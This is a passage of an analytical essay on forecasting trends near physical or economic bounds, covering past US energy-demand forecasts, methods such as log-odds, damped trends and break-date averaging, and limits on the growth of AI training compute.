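| 1989 | 1.9% | 2.3% |

In 1988, John Sterman of MIT showed that a rule extending average recent growth could reproduce decades of published forecasts of American energy use. A forecaster who follows such a rule will be too high for years after a slowdown, because the average still includes the fast years, and then too low once it consists of the slowest years. NERC's forecasts followed this pattern, falling below the true growth rate in about 1983 and continuing to fall. Decades later, Utility Dive reported that NERC expected summer peak demand to grow by only 0.99% a year, the lowest rate on record. The growth of data centres has since raised such forecasts again.

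The early errors were expensive because utilities order power stations based on such forecasts and take many years to build them. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, notes that American utilities announced no new nuclear plants after 1979 and cancelled about half of those they had announced or begun.

### The efficiency bound and the oil shocks

The plateau in efficiency came before the oil embargo of October 1973, but this timing alone does not show that it was the main cause of the slowdown in electricity sales. Sales grew by 7.0% a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 2.3% a year over the next ten years, a fall of 4.7 points. GDP growth fell from about 4.3% to 2.2%, which accounts for 2.1 of those points if electricity use moves in proportion to GDP. The other 2.6 points came from changes in electricity use per dollar of GDP, which depends partly on prices.

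The efficiency bound could have caused only part of the slowdown in electricity demand growth. Fuel made up roughly a fifth of the price of electricity in 1970 and two fifths in 1980. A 2% yearly gain in efficiency would therefore have lowered the price by about 0.4% a year at the start of the decade and 0.8% at the end. If demand rises by 1% for each 1% fall in price, which is close to what Allen and colleagues assumed for households in their low forecast, the end of the efficiency gains reduced demand growth by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

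Rising fuel prices added far more to the cost of generating electricity than the end of efficiency gains did. The price utilities paid per unit of heat roughly quadrupled between 1973 and 1980, and doubled after inflation. Seven more years of efficiency gains at the old pace would have offset about a sixth of the real increase. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the forecast errors of 1974–1983 to the unexpected economic slowdown, combined with either the unexpected persistence of higher prices or underestimating how strongly customers would respond to them.

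This arithmetic leaves out part of Hirsh's case. Utilities had also cut costs by building ever larger generating units, and those gains ended at about the same time because the largest units broke down too often. The effect of this soft limit is harder to measure. But a forecaster in 1970 who knew only the heat-engine formula would have had good reason to lower the 7% by less than one percentage point, and would still have been badly wrong.

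### The forecasts for 2000

*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared dozens of forecasts of total American energy use with actual use. Use in 2000 was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the range of forecasts published in the 1970s. The table includes some of the paper's examples, the two forecasts by Allen and colleagues, and two 1979 studies that Joskow examined.

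| Forecast | Year made | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | 141 | +34% |
| Last official forecast before the embargo | 1972 | 201 | +91% |
| The same, revised | 1975 | 172 | +64% |
| Allen and colleagues | 1976 | 107 to 133 | +2% to +26% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +60% |
| Resources for the Future | 1979 | 120 | +15% |
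| Ford Foundation | 1979 | 127 | +21% |

The 1972 forecast extended growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Its author lowered it after the embargo, but the cut was less than a third of the eventual error. Bad price forecasts do not explain all of these errors. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out about right, but their forecast of total energy use was still 60% too high. Craig and colleagues blame models that treated the past link between energy and output as fixed, and so underestimated how much energy new technology and government policy could save.

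In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr plotted the share of energy that went into making electricity, found that it grew by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share that year was 33%. Starr did not mention that a share cannot exceed 100%, a limit his trend would have reached by about 2027.

The physicist Amory Lovins was the exception. In 1976 he sketched a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy to show that the country could manage with far less energy, and his total for 2000 was almost exactly right. But his path had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was rising by 1.7% a year, and renewables supplying 26% of it, when they supplied 7%. When researchers asked energy experts to grade the major studies of the decade, those who favoured nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest mark, and those who favoured renewables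 gave it an A−.

Allen and colleagues, at the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, reached a similar total with a more conventional method. They estimated GNP from the future number of workers, most of whom were already born, and from past growth in output per worker. They tied some energy uses to GNP and others to the number of people, households and cars. They argued that many of those uses were close to saturation. In 1972 the United States had 200,000 more registered cars than licensed drivers, and nearly every household already owned a stove, a refrigerator and a television.

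The same reasoning worked well in California. By the late 1970s nearly all households in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission concluded that this source of growth was almost exhausted and that growth in electricity demand would slow. Growth did slow, and the electricity that homes used for cooling changed little between 1975 and 1999. But as Craig and colleagues point out, the forecast could have failed if people had built much larger houses or kept them cooler.

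In 1979, Resources for the Future expected Americans to drive 38% more miles by 2000, but they drove about 150% more. They also bought heavier vehicles. Saturation limited cars per driver, but not miles per car or fuel per mile.

### Errors that cancel

The 1963 forecast of energy use by Resources for the Future was almost exactly right for 1980 because two errors happened to cancel. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and missed the slowdown of the 1970s. Its forecast for 2000 was a third too high.

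The low forecast by Allen and colleagues was also accurate partly by luck. It put the US population in 2000 at 245 million and energy use per person at 414 million British thermal units. The actual figures were about 280 million and about 354 million. Population was 12% too low and energy per person 17% too high, so total energy use was only 2% too high. They also expected the real price of oil to be 2.4 times its 1975 level, but in 2000 it was slightly below that level.

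The 1979 forecast by Resources for the Future was too high for industry and too low for transport. Industry used 33 quads in 2000 against a forecast of 47, mainly because manufacturing shrank from 22.5% of GDP to 15.8%. Transport used 27 quads against a forecast of 16, though part of that gap came from differing definitions. Joskow concludes that this study and the Ford Foundation's 1979 study have stood the test of time very well, but they overstated the growth in energy use since 1976 by 60–80%. Joskow says they forecast a fall in energy intensity of about a third, against an actual fall of 36%. The studies' own totals and growth rates imply smaller falls, about 28% for Resources for the Future and 21% for the Ford Foundation.

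O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, split the errors in the reference projections the EIA had published since 1982 into GDP and energy-intensity parts to see whether they cancelled. Projections of total energy use were off by about 2% up to nine years ahead and about 4% at 10 to 13 years. At ten years or more, the errors largely cancelled because projected GDP was typically over 15% too high and intensity over 15% too low. For example, if GDP is 16% too high and intensity 17% too low, projected energy use is 1.16 × 0.83 = 0.96 of the true figure, an error of 4%.

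The two errors are partly connected, because a model that projects more output per person will also predict that people replace old equipment sooner. But O'Neill and Desai argue that the intensity error is a real fault in the energy model. It may come from overestimating energy prices, underestimating how much more energy people use as they get richer, or being too optimistic about efficiency. They found no improvement since 1982. They also warn that correcting only one error would make the forecast of total energy use worse. Few of the projections reached beyond ten years, so the size of the long-range errors is uncertain, although their direction was consistent.

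Using the parts of an energy forecast separately is risky. A government that sets a target for intensity, as the United States did for carbon intensity in 2002, needs a reliable forecast of intensity. A good record of forecasting total energy use does not show that the intensity forecast is reliable.

### A cap on the fall in intensity

Every use of energy has a physical minimum, so intensity cannot fall at a steady rate forever in an economy that keeps making the same things. Lightfoot and Green tried to quantify this limit for the world by dividing energy use into three parts, estimating the greatest efficiency each could reach by 2100, and adding up the results.

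| Use of energy | Share in 1995 | Energy per unit of output in 2100 (1990 = 100) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 38% | 54 | 20.5 |
| Transport fuels | 19% | 33 | 6.3 |
| Homes, industry and commerce | 43% | 31 | 13.3 |
| Total | 100% | | 40.1 |

A fall in energy intensity from 100 to 40.1 over 110 years averages 0.83% a year. Shifts from heavy industry towards services would add 0.16 to 0.30 percentage points, bringing the rate to 1.0–1.1% a year. Power stations limit the overall decline because their efficiency improves less than that of cars. Lightfoot and Green assume that average generating efficiency rises from 28.9% to 53.6%, mostly because half of all electricity would come from gas at 60% efficiency, while cars become four times as efficient.

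The cap matters for climate policy because a slower fall in energy intensity means the world needs more carbon-free energy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios in which intensity fell by between 0.57% and 2.18% a year, and by at least 1.1% in three quarters of them. Over the past century the actual rate was about 1%, or 0.7% if countries' output is compared using purchasing power.

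Critics replied that the estimates were too cautious. The energy researcher Danny Harvey argued that Lightfoot and Green had counted only better devices, and that redesigning whole buildings could raise efficiency by up to 600%. Others expected intensity to fall by 2–3% a year. Baksi and Green (2007), in *Calculating economy-wide energy intensity decline rate*, tested these claims by assuming gains of 600% in homes and commerce and 400% in transport and industry. The rate of decline rose only from 1.03% to 1.25% a year. Electricity generation, where they kept the old limit, grew to 61% of all energy use, so its slow progress largely determined the overall rate. They calculated that a steady 2% annual decline would require gains of roughly 450% to 1,080%, depending on the sector.

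The weak point of their reply is that it depends on the limit for power stations. The heat-engine formula applies to stations that burn fuel or split atoms. Solar panels and wind turbines have limits too, but energy statistics usually count the electricity they produce as the energy used, with no conversion loss. If such sources raised the average measured efficiency of generation to 90%, the 0.83% would become 1.04%, and the 1.25% about 1.5%. Many of the other limits are judgements. Lightfoot and Green assumed, for instance, that aircraft, ships and trains would double their efficiency. The cap as a whole is therefore a soft limit, although a few of its components are hard bounds.

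Recent data do not yet contradict the cap on the decline in energy intensity. The International Energy Agency's 2024 efficiency review estimated that world intensity fell about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and about 1% in both 2023 and 2024. In 2023 governments agreed to aim for 4% a year by 2030. Baksi and Green's central case puts intensity in 2100 at 32% of its 1990 level, which allows a total logarithmic decline of ln(1/0.32) = 1.14 from 1990. The world has used up roughly 0.45 of that. The remaining 0.69 would last until about 2100 at 1% a year, about 2060 at 2%, and the early 2040s at 4%. The cap barely constrains a ten-year forecast, but a scenario in which intensity falls 2% a year all century needs an explanation of how the world would exceed the cap.

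### Answers for energy

The heat-engine formula dates from 1824, and by the early 1960s engineers knew which steam temperatures cost more than they saved. The bound was therefore known and quantified before the trend in electricity prices reversed. Lightfoot and Green also quantified a bound on world energy intensity well in advance, but their numbers are easier to dispute.

Utilities did not build the limit on power-station efficiency into their demand forecasts. NERC's yearly cuts to its forecasts are a clear case of assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions. Forecasters who allowed for saturation, such as Allen and colleagues and the California commission, did much better, although some of the errors in Allen and colleagues' forecast cancelled out.

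Growth in electricity demand slowed abruptly in 1973–74, but the ten-year forecasts did not match the slower growth until about 1983. The 1977 forecast was 3.4 percentage points a year too high, and the last official forecast for 2000 made before the embargo was nearly double the outcome. A forecaster who dated the break from the plateau in power-station efficiency would have expected it several years too early and greatly underestimated its size.

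Gas turbines eventually provided a way around the efficiency limit on steam plants. A combined-cycle station burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to raise steam for a second. Because the gas enters far hotter than any steam, the station's efficiency can exceed 60%, and is limited instead by how much heat the turbine blades can withstand. Gas turbines already existed in the 1960s, but neither of the 1979 studies forecast a future for gas in power generation, and federal law restricted its use in new stations from 1978 to 1987. By 2003, as Joskow notes, gas turbines made up almost all of the 150,000 megawatts that American companies had added in five years. Better cars, appliances and buildings and a shift towards services took the place of cheap energy, so the trend in GDP did not break as sharply as the trend in energy use.

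## Ways to adjust the forecast

A forecaster who knows that a driver is near its bound can adjust the forecast in at least five ways, which give widely different results.

Suppose a region's broadband revenue is the share of households that subscribe times what each subscriber pays. Half of households subscribe. The share is growing by 6 log points a year and the average payment by 4, so revenue grows by 10. Extrapolating this growth multiplies revenue by e^1.0 = 2.72 in ten years and by 7.39 in twenty. But at its current rate, the share would reach 100% after ln(1/0.5) / 0.06 = 11.6 years.

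### Forecasting the drivers separately

The first method forecasts each input separately and adds up the results by growth accounting. If the share keeps rising at the same pace until it reaches 100% and then stops, the ten-year forecast is still 2.72, but the twenty-year forecast drops to 4.45.

Forecasting the parts separately helps only if the forecaster can predict them well enough to improve on a direct forecast of the total. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts of technology costs based on cumulative production with forecasts based on a plain time trend. In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size. This is expected when production grows steadily, because cumulative production then rises in step with time. The methods give different forecasts only when production growth changes pace, as Way and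 colleagues expect for solar power once it supplies most energy. An average over many years of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare when a driver nears its bound.

Forecasting components separately can also make the total less accurate if their errors had been cancelling out. In the official US energy projections, correcting only GDP or only energy intensity would have had this effect.

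### Log-odds for a share

A forecaster can keep a projected share p between 0 and 100% by extending its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), along a straight line and converting the result back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The log-odds are 0 at a share of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. When a share grows by g log points a year, its log-odds grow by g / (1 − p). For broadband that is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 a year, so z rises from 0 to 1.2 in ten years and the share reaches 77%. Revenue is then 2.29 times its present level, and 4.08 times after twenty years.

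A straight line in log-odds is a logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%, so a forecaster who uses one assumes both that ceiling and that path. Hyndman, in *Forecasting within limits*, generalizes the log-odds formula to any range from a to b as ln((x − a) / (b − x)). Thompson (1989) suggested using such a formula even where theory sets no limits, with bounds chosen by judgement, because forecasts and their error ranges may otherwise include values that nobody believes. If a fifth of households will never subscribe, for example, b is 80%, the share reaches only 71% in ten years, and revenue grows 2.13 times.

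Chauncey Starr's forecast that electricity would take 50% of American energy in 2000 offers a rough test of extending a trend in log-odds. His trend implies a share of about 20% in 1965. Extending the log-odds from there gives 44% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. Log-odds would have removed about a third of his error, and the rest came from a slowdown unrelated to the bound.

A forecast still needs the bound when software picks the model. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated series that level off along a logistic curve and used them to test classical methods and AI models trained on very large collections of series. Google's TimesFM-3 did well up to 12 steps ahead. They tested three AI models at 25 to 48 steps, and all three forecast a decline although the true level stayed flat.

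### Damped trends

A damped trend is an extrapolation whose growth shrinks by a fixed fraction each period. If l is the latest level, b the latest growth and φ a damping factor between 0 and 1, the forecast h periods ahead is

ŷ(h) = l + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b

With φ at 0.9, growth of 10 points this year becomes 9.0 next year, 8.1 the year after and 3.5 in the tenth year. The sum in brackets can never exceed φ / (1 − φ), which is 9, so total future growth is at most nine times this year's. Broadband revenue would reach 1.80 times its current level in ten years, or 2.14 times with φ at 0.95.

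Most of the evidence for damping trends comes from the M competitions, in which entrants forecast thousands of series and the organisers hold back the later values. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie found in 1985 that damping improved longer forecasts on the 1,001 series of the first competition, and concluded that noisier series need more damping. A similar comparison on the 3,003 series of the third competition, M3, also found that damping helped. The Theta method, which had the lowest percentage error in M3, in effect extrapolates half of the fitted trend. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put "dampen trends" first among their five principles and built a simple method that halves the average past change. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) calls damped-trend smoothing very robust and hard to outperform.

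*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that, across 100,000 series, none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a benchmark that averages three smoothing methods, one of them damped. AI models have improved since then. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 beat the same benchmark in all 29 comparisons where the difference was significant.

These results have two limits for a forecaster worried about a bound. The M4 organisers hid what each series measured, so no entrant could know that a driver was running out. The contest also asked for forecasts only six years ahead on yearly data, and damping can do harm over longer periods. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies kept their pace for about eleven years on average, with no damping. If someone in 2010 had known that solar costs were about to fall by 15% a year, and had damped that trend with φ at 0.9, their forecast for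 2020 would have been almost twice the actual cost.

Damping the whole of the growth also slows inputs that have no bound. In the broadband example the average payment could go on rising after the share had stopped, yet with φ at 0.9 revenue could never pass 2.46 times its present level. It makes more sense to damp only the bounded driver, and to choose φ so that its remaining growth exactly uses up the room left. If the room left is R and present growth is g, then φ / (1 − φ) = R / g, which gives

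φ = R / (R + g)

For the share this is 0.693 / 0.753 = 0.9203. Revenue then grows 2.21 times in ten years and 3.90 times in twenty.

### People who damp by instinct

People who extend a graph by eye usually draw the continuation too flat. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) investigated why with three online experiments. In the first, participants saw 50 past sales figures and marked where they expected the next eight. Their forecasts were too low for curves that were getting steeper, as earlier studies had found, but too high for curves that were flattening out. In the second, participants saw straight lines and were paid for accuracy. They underestimated the steep lines and overestimated the shallow ones, and they forecast higher values for the same line when the other graphs they saw were steep.

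In the third experiment, each person saw only one graph, to test whether the errors came from people drifting towards the average of the graphs in the experiment. Both errors remained. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people carry an idea of typical growth from everyday life, where fast growth usually slows, and pull every forecast towards it. They cite a 1983 study in which Israelis, who were used to high inflation, damped their forecasts of rising food prices much less than Canadians did.

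Flattening a trend by eye is sensible on average, for the same reason that damping works in the M competitions. It can fail badly near a bound, because people respond to how steep the line is and ignore how much room is left. A share that has crept up to 97% makes a shallow line, and people extend shallow lines too far. A forecaster who flattens a trend by eye and then applies a damping factor may also count the same expected slowdown twice.

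### Averaging over break dates

The fourth method treats the date of the break as unknown. The forecaster lists possible dates, gives each a probability, works out the outcome for each and averages:

expected multiple = Σ pᵢ × e^(gTᵢ + (g − d)(H − Tᵢ))

H is the length of the forecast, g is growth before the break, d is the part of g that comes from the bounded driver, and Tᵢ is the number of years before the break in case i. For broadband, g is 10 log points and d is 6.

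| Break in the share | Probability | Growth over ten years (log points) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 3 | 0.3 | 3 × 10 + 7 × 4 = 58 | 1.79 |
| After year 6 | 0.4 | 6 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 76 | 2.14 |
| Not within ten years | 0.3 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 2.72 |

The mean is 0.3 × 1.79 + 0.4 × 2.14 + 0.3 × 2.72 = 2.21. Plain extrapolation gives 2.72, which is 23% higher and correct only if the trend doesn't break. The share stalls at 60% if the break comes after year 3 and at 72% if it comes after year 6.

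Averaging the three cases year by year gives growth of 10 points in years 1 to 3, 8.2 in years 4 to 6 and 5.8 after that. The average looks much like a damped trend with φ at about 0.95, although growth in each case changes abruptly. This similarity may be one reason damping works for series whose breaks nobody can date. A planner should still keep the three cases, since a network built for 2.21 times the revenue fits none of them exactly.

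The forecast so far includes nothing to replace the share when it stops growing. Another input might replace it, for example if subscribers started to buy mobile service from the same company. The table gives the expected ten-year multiple for different probabilities of a replacement and for three possible effects of the new input.

| Chance that another input takes over | It restores all the lost growth at once | It restores half at once | It restores all, after three years |
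|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.26 |
| 50% | 2.46 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| 100% | 2.72 | 2.44 | 2.40 |

Even if a replacement driver is certain to arrive, a three-year delay leaves a gap of more than a tenth. The forecast changes about as much with the chance of replacement as with the break dates, so a forecaster who has studied only the bound still needs to estimate that chance.

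The probabilities are the weak part of the method. The forecaster can calculate possible break dates with the formula for the years until a bound. For chip voltage in 2000, plausible floors put the break four to seven years ahead. Dividing the probability among those years takes judgement, but the forecaster can revise the division as time passes. If year 4 passes with growth clearly still at 10 points, the first case is ruled out, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.57 and 0.43, and the expected multiple rises to 2.39.

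Evidence for averaging is indirect because it comes from combining other kinds of forecasts. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) combined a forecast based on the whole history with one based only on data since the first detected break, and equal weights gave good and stable results. Castle, Doornik and Hendry also included averaging sensible forecasts among the principles they drew from the M4 forecasting competition.

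The next table compares the broadband forecasts. For the average after twenty years, the share in the third case stops rising when it reaches 100%.

| Method | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Plain extrapolation | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Share keeps its pace to 100%, then stops | 2.72 | 4.45 |
| Log-odds for the share | 2.29 | 4.08 |
| Damping the share only, φ from the room left | 2.21 | 3.90 |
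| Average over break dates | 2.21 | 3.41 |
| Damping all growth, φ = 0.95 | 2.14 | 3.38 |
| Damping all growth, φ = 0.9 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

Over ten years, four of the six adjusted forecasts lie between 2.14 and 2.29, so choosing among them matters less than deciding to adjust. Over twenty years the forecasts diverge, because they differ on whether growth ends or only slows.

### Waiting and correcting

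A forecaster can also keep using the trend until it breaks and then correct the forecast quickly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) describe a procedure for this in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*.

1. Forecast one period ahead. If the error is too large to be ordinary noise, add a one-off correction for that period and keep the old trend.
2. Forecast the next period. After an outlier or a faulty measurement, the old trend works again. After a trend break, the second error has the same sign and is larger.
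3. Replace the corrections with a new trend that starts at the break, and test whether it explains the errors. The new trend may be straight or may flatten out.

In tests on simulated series with 80 observations before the break, when the change in growth was at least four times the noise, the procedure detected it after one observation more than 90% of the time. When the change was twice the noise, two observations were enough.

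Castle and colleagues then applied the procedure to British consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, when inflation rose above 9% and fell again. The procedure found four breaks. The first three new trends were each based on two large errors, and the last on only one. The forecasts made from April 2022 covered the next 16 months, including the peak and much of the fall in inflation, and missed the price level by about half a percent on average. The uncorrected model's year-ahead forecasts were very poor throughout. However, they made these forecasts after the event, and the first two corrected trends each lasted only about five months before the next break.

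Even when the method works, the correction can come too late. Suppose the broadband share stalls after year 3 and the forecaster recognises this at the end of year 5. The forecast for year 5 was 13% too high, which is tolerable. But the forecast for year 10 was 52% too high, and anyone who built a network based on it has already spent the money. American utilities were in this position with the nuclear plants they cancelled.

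In the simulations, adding a new trend to an unbroken series also made forecasts slightly worse, and the effect had not quite disappeared after four observations. *postshock* (2026) notes a similar drawback in older corrections, which reduce bias but may make the errors more variable. It proposes estimating the size of a shift from similar past cases instead of from the latest error alone. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) weights the corrected and uncorrected forecasts by their recent performance, so that a harmful correction loses influence.

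Correction also goes wrong if the forecaster mistakes a gradual break for a sudden one. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) forecast shares in four regions through a break in 2020. The model that applied the whole shift at once gave error ranges that were too narrow while the change was under way. Drivers usually slow gradually as they near a bound, so this mistake is easy to make.

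### How wide ordinary errors are

Two bad observations are enough only if the series is quiet. Farmer and Lafond worked out how far a plain extrapolation should miss when no trend has changed. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, m the number of past years behind the estimated trend and τ the number of years ahead, the standard deviation of the error is about

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Under the root, τ accounts for accumulated noise and τ²/m for error in the estimated growth rate. Across the technologies studied, K was close to 0.02 + 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so faster trends are noisier. A trend of 10 log points a year has a typical K of 9.6. With 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast then has a standard error of 37 log points, or about 50 after allowing for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. The break after year 6 in the broadband example lowers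 the outcome by 24 points, so in a series this noisy it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecast error.

The same figures give the time a break can stay hidden. If the forecaster knows the old trend exactly, a fall in growth of d points takes about (2K/d)² years to reach two standard errors from zero.

| Yearly improvement before the break | Typical noise K | Years to notice a complete stop | Years to notice a halving |
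|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5 | 12 | 50 |
| 5% | 5.8 | 5 | 22 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 4 | 15 |
| 50% | 40 | 3 | 10 |

These waits are somewhat underestimated, because the old trend is an estimate and runs of bad years can nearly double the wait. They are much longer than the one or two observations in the simulations by Castle and colleagues, mainly because those simulations use the older model, in which a bad year doesn't affect later years and the gap between the old trend and the data soon exceeds the noise. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the effects of bad years carry forward, so the noise grows along with the gap. For a break of 6 points and a K of 9.6, the wait is about four years in the older model and about ten in theirs.

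A forecaster who knows about the bound can recognize a break sooner. Suppose growth in year 4 comes in at 4 points instead of 10, in a quiet series with a K of 3. A forecaster who had put the chance of a break after year 3 at 30% should raise it to 76%. One who had no reason to expect a break and had put the chance at 3% should raise it only to 19%. With a K of 9.6, the same result should raise the 30% only to 34%.

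### When plain extrapolation is still the best choice

Adjusting the forecast reduces the error less when the series is noisy, and increases it when the break does not come. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in log points) of the ten-year broadband forecast, with the trend estimated from 20 years of data. The adjusted forecast is the average of the log forecasts across break dates.

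| | Noise of 3 points a year | Noise of 9.6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Break probabilities correct: plain extrapolation | 30 | 46 |
| Break probabilities correct: adjusted | 20 | 41 |
| No break happens: plain extrapolation | 12 | 37 |
| No break happens: adjusted | 25 | 43 |

In the quiet series, adjusting the forecast cuts the error by a third if the probabilities are right and doubles it if no break comes. In the noisy series, it cuts the error by about an eighth in the first case and can raise it by about a sixth in the second. The forecaster's confidence in the bound therefore matters most for quiet series such as population, where a false alarm adds a lot of error but a real break is easy to detect.

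Plain extrapolation remains the better forecast when the bound lies far beyond the forecast, like the 100% bound on the share of American workers in research, when the bounded driver contributes little, as power-station efficiency did to electricity demand, or when the limit is soft and people have time to move it. A 10% chance that the broadband share stalls after year 3 should lower the ten-year forecast by only about 4 log points, too little to notice in a noisy series.

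Farmer and Lafond also found that errors shrank as they used more past years, up to 16, the most they could test on enough technologies. A forecaster who sees no specific reason for a break should therefore use the longest record available and publish the error range with the forecast.

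## AI training compute and the forecasts that depend on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in total, according to *Trends in AI* by the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 2026). Models have improved largely because of this growth, and many forecasts of AI progress assume it will continue.

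Unlike the historical cases, this trend has not visibly broken, so forecasts of a break may still turn out wrong. Outsiders could miss a break for a while, because Epoch has limited data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

### Three sources of growth

Training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the training run, so the growth rates of these three factors add on a log scale. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large models that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. In an earlier breakdown, Epoch AI attributed 48% of compute growth among the five largest models to more chips and most of the rest to better chips.

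| Source | Growth per year | Log points per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | about 2.2 times | 77 | 48% |
| Better chips (remainder) | about 1.6 times | 50 | 31% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 34 | 21% |
| Total | 5 times | 161 | 100% |

If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces them, growth falls from 5 times a year to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6 times.

According to Epoch's page on run length, longer runs account for about a third of growth, not a fifth. That figure starts in 2018, while the estimate that run length grows 1.4 times a year starts in 2020. The choice of models also matters. Among the ten largest models, more chips explain only 40% of growth, which leaves more for the other two sources. Epoch also used to estimate total growth at 4 to 5 times a year. If total growth were 4 times a year and run length grew 1.5 times, the top of its range, longer runs would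 account for 29%. These differences probably explain most of the gap. If a third is right, growth would fall from 5 times a year to 2.9 once runs stop getting longer.

### The longest useful training run

Developers could in principle train a model for years. The limit comes from the cost of starting early. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can do more computing by starting sooner, but it then has to use older chips and training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date achieves an effective amount of computing proportional to

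T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and T is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's central estimate.

Epoch expects run lengths to reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Much of the uncertainty comes from the limit, which Epoch puts between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Growing 1.4 times a year, run lengths would have reached 6.1 months in about May 2026 and would reach 14.2 months in late 2028.

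This limit is soft. Under the formula, a 12-month run achieves only 6% less effective compute than an 8.6-month run, so a company with a reason to run longer would lose little. A 6-month run also achieves only about 6% less. Developers therefore gain little from lengthening runs beyond six months, and the trend could end well before 2027 without anyone reaching the calculated limit.

Faster progress also shortens the limit. If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, g would rise to 2.5 and the best run length would drop to 4.8 months.

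Epoch suggests that building clusters faster or spreading one run across several clusters could replace longer runs as a source of compute growth. To keep training compute growing by a factor of 5 a year, the number of chips per run would have to grow by a factor of about 3.0 a year instead of 2.2.

### Shares that cannot pass 100%

Some of the growth in the leading companies' compute comes from their rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's stock tripled. At those rates, starting from a 20% share, the formula for the years until a bound gives ln(1/0.2) / ln(4/3) = 5.6 years, so the two companies would use all of the world's compute in 2031. If the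 world's stock grows only 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of new chip capacity, they would reach that point in 3.4 years, in 2029. The actual limit is below 100%, because other companies will keep some chips.

After that, the two companies' compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 each year, so to keep compute growing fourfold a year, the world would have to spend 4 / 1.49 = 2.7 times as much on AI chips and data centres each year. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. At that growth rate, it would reach nearly a fifth of world output in three years and pass 100% in less than five. Only an enormous acceleration of economic growth could change this result much.

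*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of single training systems. It calculates that a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which nobody is likely to pay unless AI has become far more profitable. Once spending stops rising, only better chips add compute, and compute growth drops from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times. Matching the growth of 2022–2028 would then take 22 years. One reader replied that growth would be closer to 1.56 times a year, because chip factories would keep expanding.

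A company can also devote a larger share of its own compute to training, though that share cannot pass 100% either. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so its training runs had room to grow faster than its total compute.

### Building time and power

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow long before spending reached such levels. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns from one project before they pay for a larger one, so longer projects also delay the next investment. On the old trend,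 OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Edelman and Ho estimated about 2035, which implies that spending would grow about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.2.

They allowed that the effect could be smaller, because xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects typically took up to two years, and because investors might find other ways to judge returns. They also expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, as companies moved compute from other uses into training.

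The slowdown has not yet appeared in company spending. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, faster than the 2.2 that Edelman and Ho started from. Chip sales give Edelman and Ho more support. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. The two companies are growing faster than their suppliers, which they can do only until they can no longer take a larger share of the chips.

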